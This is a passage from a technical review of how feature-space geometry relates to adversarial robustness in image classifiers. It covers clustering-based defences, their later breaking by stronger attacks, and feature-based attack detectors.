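Robustness could still depend on geometry in a weaker way. The TRADES networks label their training images correctly with a flat boundary, so their features must be separated to some degree, and the penalty stops attacks from moving the outputs far. The experiment rules out only the stronger claim that more compactness and more even spacing always go with more robustness. It is less clear why TRADES prevents the collapse. Su and colleagues don't explain it, and they suggest that the standard theory of neural collapse may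 be unable to, because it treats the feature vectors as free variables and so can't represent a change to the input.

### Animals on one side, vehicles on the other

A simplex puts every pair of classes at the same distance, so a cat is as far from a dog as from a truck. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reports a different arrangement in adversarially trained networks.

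Their main measurement concerns a simplified copy of the network. They kept all the trained weights, removed the nonlinear activation functions and batch normalisation, and replaced maximum pooling with average pooling. What remains is a linear function of the image (plus a constant), which a single matrix $W$ can describe. Multiplying out the convolutional layers directly is impractical, so they computed the gradient of each class score with respect to the input. In a linear function this gradient is the same for every image, and it gives the column $W_i$ for class $i$. On CIFAR-10, $W$ has 3,072 rows and ten columns. The correlation matrix then contains the cosine of the angle between each pair of columns:

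$$C_{ij} = \frac{W_i\cdot W_j}{\|W_i\|_2\,\|W_j\|_2}.$$

In adversarially trained networks, this matrix had a block structure. The four vehicle classes (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) had cosines close to +1 with one another, as did the six animal classes, and the cosine between a vehicle and an animal was close to −1. Ordinary networks did not show such a clear division. The pattern appeared in a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18, and on several other datasets whose classes fall into natural groups.

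A network without its nonlinear parts is a poor guide to the original, and Bai and colleagues offer only an intuition for why its directions should matter. They did run two useful checks. First, they trained classifiers that were linear from the start and so needed no simplification. Adversarial training again produced the blocks, and it raised accuracy under PGD from 4.36% to 20.80% while lowering clean accuracy from 39.53% to 29.21%. Second, they measured the distances between the mean feature vectors of the classes in the full nonlinear networks. Here too, adversarial training brought the animals closer to one another and the vehicles closer to one another, relative to the largest distances.

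The groups also matched the mistakes an attacker could cause. When Bai and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained ResNet-18, they could relatively easily make it mistake one animal for another, but almost never a vehicle for an animal. This fits the view that attacks are easier when the distance in feature space is short. But cats also look more like dogs than like trucks in the images themselves, and that similarity could explain both the grouping and the mistakes. Adding a penalty that exaggerates the grouping made adversarially trained networks slightly more robust.

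Su and colleagues most likely found equal spacing because they trained for longer. They ran 400 epochs, specifically to reach the final phase, while Bai and colleagues ran 200. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 through 200 epochs and found that similarities between classes appear and later fade.

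For an attacked image of class $i$, each entry of the feature vector is multiplied by its final-layer weight for that class, which gives the entry's contribution to the class score. These contributions are averaged over each class, the cosine is taken between every two class averages, and the positive values are added up. A high total means that the classes rely on the same entries.

| Stage of adversarial training | Sharing between classes | Robust accuracy |
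|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust stage (epoch 108) | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Epoch 200 | 9.0 | 42.5% |

Wei and colleagues explain the decline with the example of wheels. A wheel helps to distinguish an automobile from a frog, but it also raises the score for "truck". Since the training label assigns all the probability to "automobile", the network can lower its training loss by relying less on wheels and more on a feature that only automobiles have, such as the shape of the roof. It then has less information from other features to use when an attacker disturbs that one.

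The evidence for this is mostly correlational. As Wei and colleagues acknowledge, the network also memorises its training images in the later epochs, and that alone could reduce robustness on new ones. Their stronger evidence comes from training with softer labels from a teacher network, which spread some of the weight over similar classes. With these labels, the feature sharing between classes and the robustness both largely survived. Their score does not measure the distances between class means, so it can't show how blocks turn into a simplex. Still, the results suggest that related classes share many features at the most robust stage of adversarial training, and that maximum separation between all classes would reduce this sharing.

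### Recovering an image from its feature vector

These measurements describe how the classes lie relative to one another. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, asked what it takes to move a single feature vector to a chosen place. They started with one image, $x_1$, and changed it until its feature vector matched that of an unrelated image, $x_2$:

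$$\min_{\delta}\ \|F(x_1+\delta)-F(x_2)\|_2,$$

where $F$ stands for the layers up to the penultimate one. They used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and on a version of it with fewer, broader classes. In an ordinary network, the search succeeded almost without altering the picture. The result still looked like $x_1$, although its features were nearly identical to those of $x_2$. In an adversarially trained network, the same search turned $x_1$ into something that resembled $x_2$. The feature vector contained enough information to rebuild a recognisable version of the image it came from.

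It also worked when the search started from random noise, and when $x_2$ was an artificial pattern or belonged to a class the network had never seen. Adversarial training thus affected the features well beyond the small neighbourhoods of the training images in which it operates. Single entries of the feature vector also became easier to interpret. When Engstrom and colleagues altered an image to maximise one entry in a robust network, recognisable objects and textures appeared, and the same entry gave the same concept whichever image they started from. In ordinary networks, this mostly produced patterns that meant nothing to a human.

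Judging whether two pictures look alike is subjective, but one version of the experiment measures the result numerically. Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from $x_1$ and recorded the remaining distance to the target vector, divided by that vector's length. In the ordinary network, a small change to the image was enough to get close. In the robust one, the search could not get close until the limit was far larger than the budget used in training. Dividing by the target's length means that rescaling the features would not affect the comparison. This measurement is closer to what the geometric explanation needs than any measure of collapse, because it relates the movement of the feature vector to the size of the change in the input. However, a failed search, like a failed attack, does not prove that no solution exists.

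This result is in some tension with neural collapse, since more compact classes tend to have less informative features. If all the images of a class had exactly the same feature vector, nobody could recover a particular dog from it, only a dog in general. Engstrom and colleagues' networks must therefore have kept a good deal of variation within each class, including details of the individual image.

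### Manifold capacity, and a defence that uses noise

Adversarial training might be only one of several ways to make a network robust, each with its own geometry. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) used *manifold capacity* to compare adversarial training with a defence that adds random noise inside the network.

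A manifold here is a cloud of feature vectors that belong together, such as those of all the images in a class. Suppose we label each of $P$ clouds in an $N$-dimensional space "left" or "right" at random. A flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups when there are few clouds, but almost never when there are too many. The capacity is the value of $P/N$ at which separation stops being possible. It is 2 when every cloud is a single point. Wider clouds are harder to separate, so they lower the capacity, as do clouds whose centres lie in similar directions. Dapello and colleagues define the width of a cloud as $R\sqrt{D}$, where $R$ is its radius and $D$ is the number of dimensions it effectively occupies.

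The study analysed an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained one, and two versions of VOneResNet50. In both VOneResNets, fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex replace the first layers, and their output is noisy, so the same image produces a different response each time. This noise makes the network more robust without adversarial training.

Dapello and colleagues first attacked ImageNet images from 50 classes with PGD, at small budgets of up to 1/255, and treated each class as a cloud of points in feature space. The attacks widened these clouds fastest in the ordinary network, more slowly in the noisy ones, and most slowly in the adversarially trained one. The capacity of the penultimate layer followed the same pattern as accuracy. On this evidence, the noise defence looks like a weaker form of adversarial training.

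The results for individual images were different. Fifty attacks on each of 100 images, from random starting points, produced a cloud of feature vectors that approximated the region an attacker could reach. The width of this cloud stayed roughly constant from layer to layer in the adversarially trained network, but grew in the noisy networks, as it did in the ordinary one.

The noisy networks were protected because their responses to clean and attacked versions of an image overlapped. Even without an attack, the noise spreads the responses to one image over a cloud, and the later layers have learned to give the same output across that cloud. A weak attack moves the responses to places the noise already reaches. Dapello and colleagues confirmed the overlap by training a linear classifier to distinguish clean from attacked responses to the same image. The classifier did little better than chance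 on weak attacks and improved as the attacks became stronger. The protection therefore fails once an attack pushes the responses outside the cloud.

More noise makes the clouds larger, which hides stronger attacks but also makes the clouds of different classes overlap. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack changed less regularly. Networks trained to recognise spoken words were most robust at an intermediate level of noise.

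The two defences achieve robustness through different geometry. Adversarial training limits how far an attack can move the feature vector, whereas the noise defence allows the movement and relies on later layers that already tolerate it. But the difference is less clear in the speech networks. When Dapello and colleagues trained one with noise and then switched the noise off for testing, it remained much more robust than a network trained without noise, and its clouds of attacked responses resembled those in an adversarially trained network. Training with noise apparently also makes a network limit the movement, and the overlap adds further robustness only while the noise is on.

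### Transformers and larger networks

Nearly all of these results come from convolutional networks of moderate size. There is little evidence on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with attention layers. Wei and colleagues adversarially trained a small one on CIFAR-10 and again found that classes shared more features at the most robust stage of training than at the end. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that a small vision transformer trained on handwritten digits met a relaxed criterion for neural collapse after about 400 epochs, but that experiment did not test robustness to attacks.

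*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, hardly changed how similar its internal features were for clean and corrupted images. Despite the title, the study fine-tuned the network on blurred and noisy images, with no attacker searching for the worst change, so its result does not contradict the earlier ones. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 65% to as much as 75%, which suggests that a network can become better at handling blur without any large reorganisation of its features.

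*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes the broadest recent comparison, using networks from RobustBench trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It estimates how many dimensions there are in the region of image space that a network confidently assigns to a class. More robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, although they weren't trained for that. Even for the most robust networks, the estimates were well above those for natural images, at about 250 dimensions versus 10 by one method and about 150 versus 24 by another.

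## Defences that train features to cluster and separate

If compact and well-separated features make a network robust, then training a network to produce such features should also make it robust. From 2018 onwards, several groups tried to build defences this way by adding a term to the training loss that rewards this geometry directly. Their work also tests the geometric explanation. It can show more than measurements of adversarially trained networks can, because the researcher imposes the geometry and then checks whether robustness follows. The original papers reported that it did. When other researchers attacked some of the same networks more thoroughly, the ones that relied on geometry alone had almost no robustness.

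### Center loss

The *center loss* comes from face recognition, where Wen and colleagues introduced it in 2016. Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018), in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, used it as a defence. For an image with feature vector $f$ and correct class $y$, their training loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|f - c_y\|_2^2,$$

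where $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $c_y$ is the centre of class $y$, and λ is a weight that they set to 1. The centres follow the features as training goes on. The second term pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class, but nothing in it pushes the centres apart. Used alone, it would have a useless solution, in which the network maps every image to zero. The cross-entropy term has to do the separating.

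On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under PGD from 0.81% to 29.26%. Agarwal and colleagues do not state the budget of their CIFAR-10 attacks, so the figure is hard to compare with others. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a ResNet-18 trained with the center loss kept 59.57% accuracy and a DenseNet kept 0.18%, although both had kept essentially none without it. A real gain in robustness would probably not depend so heavily on the network's design, whereas an attack can easily get stuck on one network and not on another. The center loss improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by about one percentage point at most against an attack that changes a single pixel and needs no access to the gradients.

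Their smallest experiment produced evidence against the explanation they were testing. They trained a network on handwritten digits and plotted its penultimate-layer features. Adding the center loss made the clusters tighter and raised accuracy under FGSM from about 70% to 79%. Adversarial training without the center loss raised it to 96%, but the plots showed the classes closer together.

### Prototypes that push each other away

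Mustafa and colleagues added the push that the center loss lacks. Each class $j$ has a prototype $p_j$, a point in feature space that the network learns along with its weights. For $K$ classes, the *prototype conformity loss* of one image is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{PC}} = \|f - p_y\|_2 - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\|f-p_j\|_2 + \|p_y-p_j\|_2\Big).$$

The first term pulls the feature vector towards its own prototype. The two distances inside the sum push the vector away from the other prototypes and push the prototypes away from each other. The full training loss also includes cross-entropy. Small side branches apply the same loss to earlier layers. In the original tests, this raised accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 13.56% with the loss on the penultimate layer alone to 27.23% with the loss on three layers.

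As written, this loss has no minimum. Every term is a distance, so multiplying all the features and prototypes by ten multiplies the loss by ten. Once the loss is negative, scaling them up lowers it without limit, although rescaling the features cannot affect robustness.

### Fixed, equally spaced centres

Another way to keep the centres apart is to choose them before training and never move them. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, worked out where they should go. All $K$ centres have the same length $r$, and any two of them satisfy

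$$\mu_i\cdot\mu_j = -\frac{r^2}{K-1}.$$

This is the simplex that ordinary networks approach in neural collapse. In its construction, the first centre lies along the first axis. For each later centre, the required angles to the earlier centres fix all but one of the coordinates it uses, and the required length fixes the last. The feature space needs at least $K-1$ dimensions.

The paper also proves that this arrangement is the best one in a particular sense. Suppose that the feature vectors of each class form a round Gaussian cloud of unit variance about its centre. The distance from a typical vector to the boundary with another class is then close to half the distance between the two centres. The simplex makes the smallest of these half-distances as large as possible, namely

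$$r\sqrt{\frac{K}{2(K-1)}},$$

or about 7.45 for ten classes and $r = 10$. But this is a distance in feature space. The theorem gives the largest feature margin for centres of a given length, and it places no limit on how far a small change to the image can move the feature vector.

Pang, Du and Zhu trained their networks with a cross-entropy loss based on the distances to the fixed centres. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, kept the centres and replaced the loss. Their *Max-Mahalanobis center loss* is simply

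$$\mathcal L_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac12\,\|f-\mu_y\|_2^2 .$$

A loss based on the squared distance to fixed class centres needs no separate term to keep the classes apart, since the centres cannot move. It replaces cross-entropy because cross-entropy depends only on the gaps between scores, so moving a feature vector further and further out can keep lowering it. The squared distance is smallest at the centre, so minimising it draws the features of each class into a dense cluster.

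Pang and colleagues based their argument for dense features on a theoretical result that robust learning can need far more training data than ordinary learning. They reasoned that packing the feature vectors together gives the model enough examples near each one to learn from. This is not very convincing, because packing the same 50,000 images into a smaller space adds no new images.

The fixed centres prevent the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up the features. They do not rule out the steep network in the tanh example, which maps nearly every input to one of two fixed points and would have almost no loss.

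In the original tests, a ResNet-32 trained with this loss kept 24.8% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 3.6% after ordinary training. Placing centres of the same length at random gave 18.4%, which suggested that both density and equal spacing were helping. The center loss did very little in the same comparison, with 4.4% accuracy under ten steps of PGD against 3.7% for ordinary training.

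### ClusTR

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, began with a guarantee and derived their loss from it. Take a classifier that assigns an image to the nearer of two centres, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and suppose that $\mu_1$ is nearer. If the layers that compute the features have Lipschitz constant $L$, no perturbation can change the decision as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\|f-\mu_2\|_2^2-\|f-\mu_1\|_2^2}{2L\,\|\mu_2-\mu_1\|_2}.$$

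Without the $L$, the right-hand side is the distance from $f$ to the plane halfway between the centres. The expression is therefore the feature margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, the same bound as for a linear final layer.

The method trains for only half of this guarantee. Alfarra and colleagues note that a smaller $L$ would help and cite earlier work that exploits this, but they focus on the numerator. They enlarge it with an existing clustering loss called the *Magnet Loss*. For one image it is

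$$\Big\{\alpha + \frac{\|f-\mu_{\text{own}}\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\!\!\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{other classes}}\!\! e^{-\|f-\mu_v\|_2^2/2\sigma^2}\Big\}_+ .$$

Here $\mu_{\text{own}}$ is the nearest cluster centre of the image's own class, and the sum runs over all the clusters of the other classes. A class can have several clusters, so photographs of dogs, for example, need not all gather around one point. The second term falls as the image approaches its own cluster, and the third falls as it moves away from the others. The constant α sets a margin, and the subscript + means that the loss is zero once the image is past that margin. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how far images typically lie from their own cluster centres. Multiplying all the features by ten also multiplies $\sigma^2$ by 100, so scaling the features doesn't lower this loss either.

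ClusTR first trains a network normally, then removes the final layer and fine-tunes the rest with the Magnet Loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 47.76% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 22.54% when the Magnet Loss was used from the start. It is unclear why a different starting point should double the robust accuracy, since the loss rewards the same geometry in both cases. Alfarra and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant tightly in some very small networks with two-dimensional toy data and found that the normal first phase gave larger guaranteed margins, but this check is hard to repeat on a ResNet-18.

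Alfarra and colleagues also combined ClusTR with a form of TRADES that uses a single attack step per image. This form of TRADES scored 43.42% under PGD on its own and 74.04% with ClusTR. The combined network scored 66.52% under an attack adapted to its training loss. Both of the combined network's scores are very high for 2020. The leading RobustBench entry of 2024 scores 73.71%, though under AutoAttack. Alfarra and colleagues explicitly decline to claim robustness beyond PGD attacks, and the first adapted attack lowered the score by more than seven points, which suggests that stronger ones could lower it further.

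### What later tests found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on several of these networks, using models that the original researchers had published or supplied. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The "cross-entropy only" column gives robust accuracy under the one attack in AutoAttack that uses the cross-entropy loss.

| Training method | Design | Reported | Cross-entropy only | AutoAttack |
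|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity loss (Mustafa and colleagues) | ResNet-110 | 32.32% | 8.16% | 0.28% |
| Max-Mahalanobis center loss (Pang and colleagues) | ResNet-110 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| The same loss with adversarial training (Pang and colleagues) | ResNet-32 | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.48% |
| Metric learning with adversarial training (Mao and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 50.03% | 49.65% | 47.41% |
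| Adversarial training alone (Madry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |

Mustafa and colleagues' main result was 46.7%, under ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03, for a version that also trained on attacked images. Without those images, the same test gave 27.2%. Croce and Hein give 32.32% as the published figure for the network they tested, so the later result is a large fall from 32.32% to 0.28%, and it would be misleading to describe it as a fall from 46.7%.

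Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues independently tested the Max-Mahalanobis center loss in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They designed a new attack for each of 13 recent defences, including this one, which they chose to represent defences that replace the usual training loss. Under attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). In two independent evaluations, then, networks trained with this loss had practically no robustness at the standard budget.

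Robust accuracy at a single budget is a coarse measure, though, because a defence could double every input margin and still score zero if the margins started out tiny. Pang and colleagues also measured the average Euclidean size of the smallest perturbations that the Carlini–Wagner attack found. It was 0.07 after ordinary training and with the center loss, 0.17 with the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, and between 0.63 and 0.68 after adversarial training with ordinary cross-entropy. Fixed centres may therefore enlarge the input margin a little, but these distances are only upper bounds on the margin, so the increase could also mean that the attack searched less well.

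### Why separation did not protect the images

Each of these losses acts on the feature vectors of clean images, and none includes a term for how far an attack can move those vectors. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the network steeper between the classes, as in the tanh example.

Ordinary networks develop nearly the same simplex through neural collapse and still have almost no robustness, which makes the outcome less surprising in retrospect. Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse in 2020, after the defences based on the center, prototype conformity and Max-Mahalanobis losses had been published.

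This explains why the networks were not robust, but not why they appeared to be. Here the geometry itself was partly responsible. In the Max-Mahalanobis networks with $r = 10$, the squared distance between any two of the ten centres is

$$2r^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{K-1}\Big) \approx 222.$$

If an image's features lie exactly at the centre for its class, and the network's scores are negative squared distances to the class centres, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores −222. Tramèr and colleagues found very similar scores, with the highest near 0 and the rest near −200. With a gap of 222, the softmax function gives each wrong class a probability of about $10^{-96}$, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is rounded to zero and PGD stalls.

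That explains why the table shows 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, only four points below the accuracy on clean images, but zero under the attack that uses a scale-free loss. The better the training worked, the closer the images came to their centres and the more completely the gradient vanished. In a network like this, compact classes and distant centres directly cause misleadingly high robust accuracy.

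Large scores only partly explain the defence's apparent robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues corrected for the scale alone, accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%, and removing the rest required an attack built around the defence's own decision rule. Tramèr and colleagues say the original evaluation used standard attacks on the cross-entropy loss, whereas Pang and colleagues say they adapted their attacks to the new loss. The second account fits the results better, since an attack on cross-entropy is unlikely to have brought accuracy down to 31.4%. Either way, the evaluation found no adversarial examples for nearly a third of the test images, and AutoAttack later found them for those images too.

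Mustafa and colleagues ran three checks for misleading gradients, and the defence passed all of them. Attacks with many steps did more damage than FGSM, attacks made with full knowledge of the network did more damage than attacks transferred from another network, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. AutoAttack still found an adversarial example for nearly every image. The checks can reveal an attack that fails completely, but they are poor at revealing one that succeeds on two-thirds of the images when it should have succeeded on all of them. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size reduced accuracy to 8.16% with the same cross-entropy loss, so the loss was not the main obstacle.

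### Clustering on top of adversarial training

A clustering term might still help when added to adversarial training, which already limits what an attack can do to the network's output. The last two rows of the table are the best evidence for this. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, by Mao and colleagues (2019), added a triplet loss to adversarial training. A triplet loss compares an image with one from its own class and one from another class, and penalises the network unless the image is closer to the first by a set margin. The resulting network had a reported advantage of 2.99 points over Madry and colleagues' network. Under AutoAttack the advantage was 3.37 points, while clean accuracy was about one point lower.

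So the gain held under the stronger test, and the two networks have the same design. But the comparison uses only one network from each of two research groups, which may have made different training choices. The gain is also small compared with what other changes to adversarial training have achieved. TRADES, which does not act on the features directly, reached 53.08% with the same design.

The evidence for the Max-Mahalanobis center loss is weaker. Pang and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-32 networks with their loss and with ordinary cross-entropy. Their loss raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 47.8% to 53.5% when the training attacks aimed for a particular wrong label, and from 53.9% to 55.0% when any wrong label would do. AutoAttack later reduced the network with the reported 55.0% accuracy to 43.48%, so the PGD test had overestimated its robustness by more than either gain.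 Croce and Hein did not test a matching ResNet-32 trained with ordinary cross-entropy, so their results do not show whether the loss helped or hurt.

One of the original results should have been a warning. When the attack budget doubled to 16/255, the robust accuracy of the first cross-entropy network fell from 47.8% to 16.0%, as expected, but that of its Max-Mahalanobis counterpart fell only from 53.5% to 45.1%. When doubling the budget barely reduces robustness, the attack is usually failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

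Agarwal and colleagues also combined the center loss with adversarial training and tested the combination against the basic iterative method, an early relative of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the combination raised the accuracy of a VGG-19 from 61.39% to 65.78% and that of a DenseNet from 66.34% to 72.59%. On CIFAR-100, it raised the VGG-19's accuracy by almost four points but lowered the DenseNet's by nearly nine.

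Combining a clustering term with adversarial training could also make the training less effective. Adversarial training works only if its attacks find adversarial examples, and a clustering term that flattens the gradient could make those examples harder to find. Tramèr and colleagues report that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, and they attribute this to weakened training attacks. The three defences they list do not train for clustering, so it is unclear whether the same thing happened to the Max-Mahalanobis networks.

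### Newer methods

Later work has continued to use clustering losses, with very different standards of testing. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train a network one layer at a time. Each layer has its own loss, consisting of cross-entropy plus

$$\Big|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\Big|,$$

where $d_F$ measures the squared distances between images of different classes in that layer, and $d_B$ measures those between images of the same class. Once a layer has finished training, its weights stay fixed and the next layer begins. The target ratio α is only slightly above one, 1.1 in one of the experiments, so this is a much milder demand than neural collapse or fixed centres. It asks for some separation and leaves a good deal of variation within each class.

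Ren and colleagues tested fully connected networks with three hidden layers on handwritten digits and on small greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 images, mainly with FGSM and random Gaussian noise. The new networks lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones, and the deeper layers were more robust than the earlier ones. Mustafa and colleagues' network without adversarial training kept 67.7% accuracy under FGSM but only 27.2% under PGD, so good results against FGSM are weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

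They propose that smoothness explains the robustness. In the layer-by-layer networks, the variance of the features falls more quickly from the main directions to the minor ones, and theoretical work on the brain links such fast decay to responses that change little between similar inputs. This evidence is indirect, because they measured the spread of features over a whole dataset rather than how far the features of a single image move under attack.

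Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) begin *Adversarial Feature Alignment* by criticising the argument that well-separated data make robust classification possible. Images of the same class can be further apart than the nearest images of different classes. In CIFAR-10, the largest ℓ∞ distance within a class is 1.0, the full range of colour values, while the closest pair from different classes is about 0.21 apart. A new image can therefore be closer to the wrong class than to its own, and a nearest-neighbour rule using this distance misclassifies most CIFAR-10 test images.

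They call a dataset *aligned* if any two images of the same class are closer together than any two images of different classes, and prove that a nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors on such data. Images are not aligned when compared by their pixels, so they try to align the features instead. Training searches for the perturbation, within the allowed size, that moves an image's feature vector furthest from its own class and closest to the others, then adjusts the weights to counteract that movement. This has the same structure as adversarial training, but the loss is on distances in feature space rather than on the output. Unlike the earlier clustering losses, it penalises the network when an attack can move the features a long way towards another class.

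Park and colleagues name FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack as the representative attacks for their setting. They report higher robust accuracy than earlier methods that combine adversarial training with contrastive losses, which likewise pull some pairs of images together and push others apart. Clean accuracy was lower than with ordinary cross-entropy training, by 1.86% on CIFAR-10 and 8.91% on CIFAR-100. They got their best results by combining the new loss with TRADES and training on extra images from a diffusion model. TRADES and extra synthetic images each improve robustness without any clustering term, so these results alone cannot show how much the feature geometry contributed.

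## Detecting attacks by where their features fall

A defence can also leave the network unchanged and refuse to classify suspicious inputs. Many detectors for image classifiers, like some for language models, reject an input when its feature vector lies in an unusual place. This is a weaker requirement than the clustering losses imposed, because the features of an attacked ship image can leave the ship cluster as long as they don't land in another class's cluster, such as the one for trucks.

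### Distance to the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, score an image by its *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class, which measures distance relative to the usual spread of the features. They compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each class's training feature vectors, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the deviations of all the vectors from their own class means. For a new image with feature vector $f$, the squared distance to class $c$ is

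$$D_c^2 = (f-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu_c).$$

The detector rejects the image if even the smallest of these distances exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the feature space has two dimensions, with the ship mean at (0, 0) and the truck mean at (16, 0). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The squared distance from a class mean is then the squared deviation along the first axis divided by 4, plus the squared deviation along the second divided by 0.25. If the classes are Gaussian, 95% of each class lies within a distance of 2.45 from its mean, so a threshold there rejects 5% of clean images.

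| Feature vector | Nearest mean | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | Ship | 3.00 | 1.50 | Accept |
| (0, 2) | Ship | 2.00 | 4.00 | Reject |
| (15, 0.2) | Truck | 1.02 | 0.64 | Accept |

The vector (0, 2) is closer to the ship mean in straight-line distance than (3, 0) is, but it lies four standard deviations away in a direction where ship vectors hardly vary. The vector (15, 0.2) is typical of a truck. If it came from an attacked photograph of a ship, the detector could not detect the attack, because the score depends only on the vector's final position.

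Lee and colleagues chose this model because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give the same formula for class probabilities as a softmax layer. A softmax layer doesn't imply that the classes are Gaussian, but in their tests, choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the network's own final layer. Their full detector computes the score at several layers and takes a weighted sum, with the weights learned from clean and attacked images.

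### Agreement among neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, check whether the training images most similar to an input support its label. In each layer λ, they find the 75 training images whose activations point in the most similar directions to the input's, and collect their labels in a list $\Omega_\lambda$. For each candidate label $j$, they count the neighbours in all layers that have a different label:

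$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda}\big|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\big|.$$

To judge how many dissenting neighbours are too many, the method also counts them for held-out clean images, using each image's correct label. The support for label $j$ is the share of those images with at least as many dissenting neighbours as the input has for $j$. The method outputs the label with the most support, and that support is the prediction's *credibility*. A credibility of 0.03, for example, means that 97% of the held-out images had fewer dissenting neighbours than the input.

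On photographs of traffic signs, most attacked images had a credibility below 0.5, while the network's own probability for its wrong answers was often above 0.9. But credibility ranks an image against clean images, so a threshold that catches most attacks will also reject the clean images that rank lowest.

Classifying an input by its neighbours can sometimes recover the correct label. This raised accuracy on traffic signs from 3.0% to 74.5% against a Carlini–Wagner attack that stopped as soon as the label changed, but only from 6.5% to 13.6% against the basic iterative method. An attack that barely crosses the boundary seems to leave many of the input's neighbours in the original class, especially in the early layers, whereas one that pushes the input further seems to move it among neighbours from the wrong class.

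### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, ignore the neighbours' labels and use only their distances. The volume of a ball in $m$ dimensions grows as $r^m$, so doubling the radius takes in about $2^m$ times as many evenly spread points. *Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) runs this reasoning backwards and infers a dimension from how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a random data point lies within a distance $r$ of $x$, then

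$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

which equals $m$ when $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. With neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5. The estimate is high when all the neighbours are about equally far away.

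Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have high LID. Natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. An attack that can change every pixel will probably push an image off that surface, to a place where its neighbours come from several classes. On CIFAR-10, they estimated each image's LID in every layer from its 20 nearest neighbours among 100 clean images, then trained a simple classifier on these estimates to recognise attacks.

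### The first detection results

All of these methods assume that attacked inputs land outside the normal clusters, whether far from every class mean, among neighbours with mixed labels or off the surface of clean data. Early results seemed to support this. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, which is the probability that a detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one (guessing would give 50%).

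| Detector | Tested by | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Lee and colleagues | 99.9% | 99.6% | 95.8% |
| LID | Lee and colleagues | 99.7% | 96.3% | 82.2% |
| LID | Ma and colleagues | 82.4% | 82.5% or 99.8% | 98.9% |

Lee and colleagues describe the 95.8% in their introduction as the share of attacks caught while 95% of clean images pass, but they list it as AUROC in their results table. The figure would normally be a stronger result under the first description than as an AUROC.

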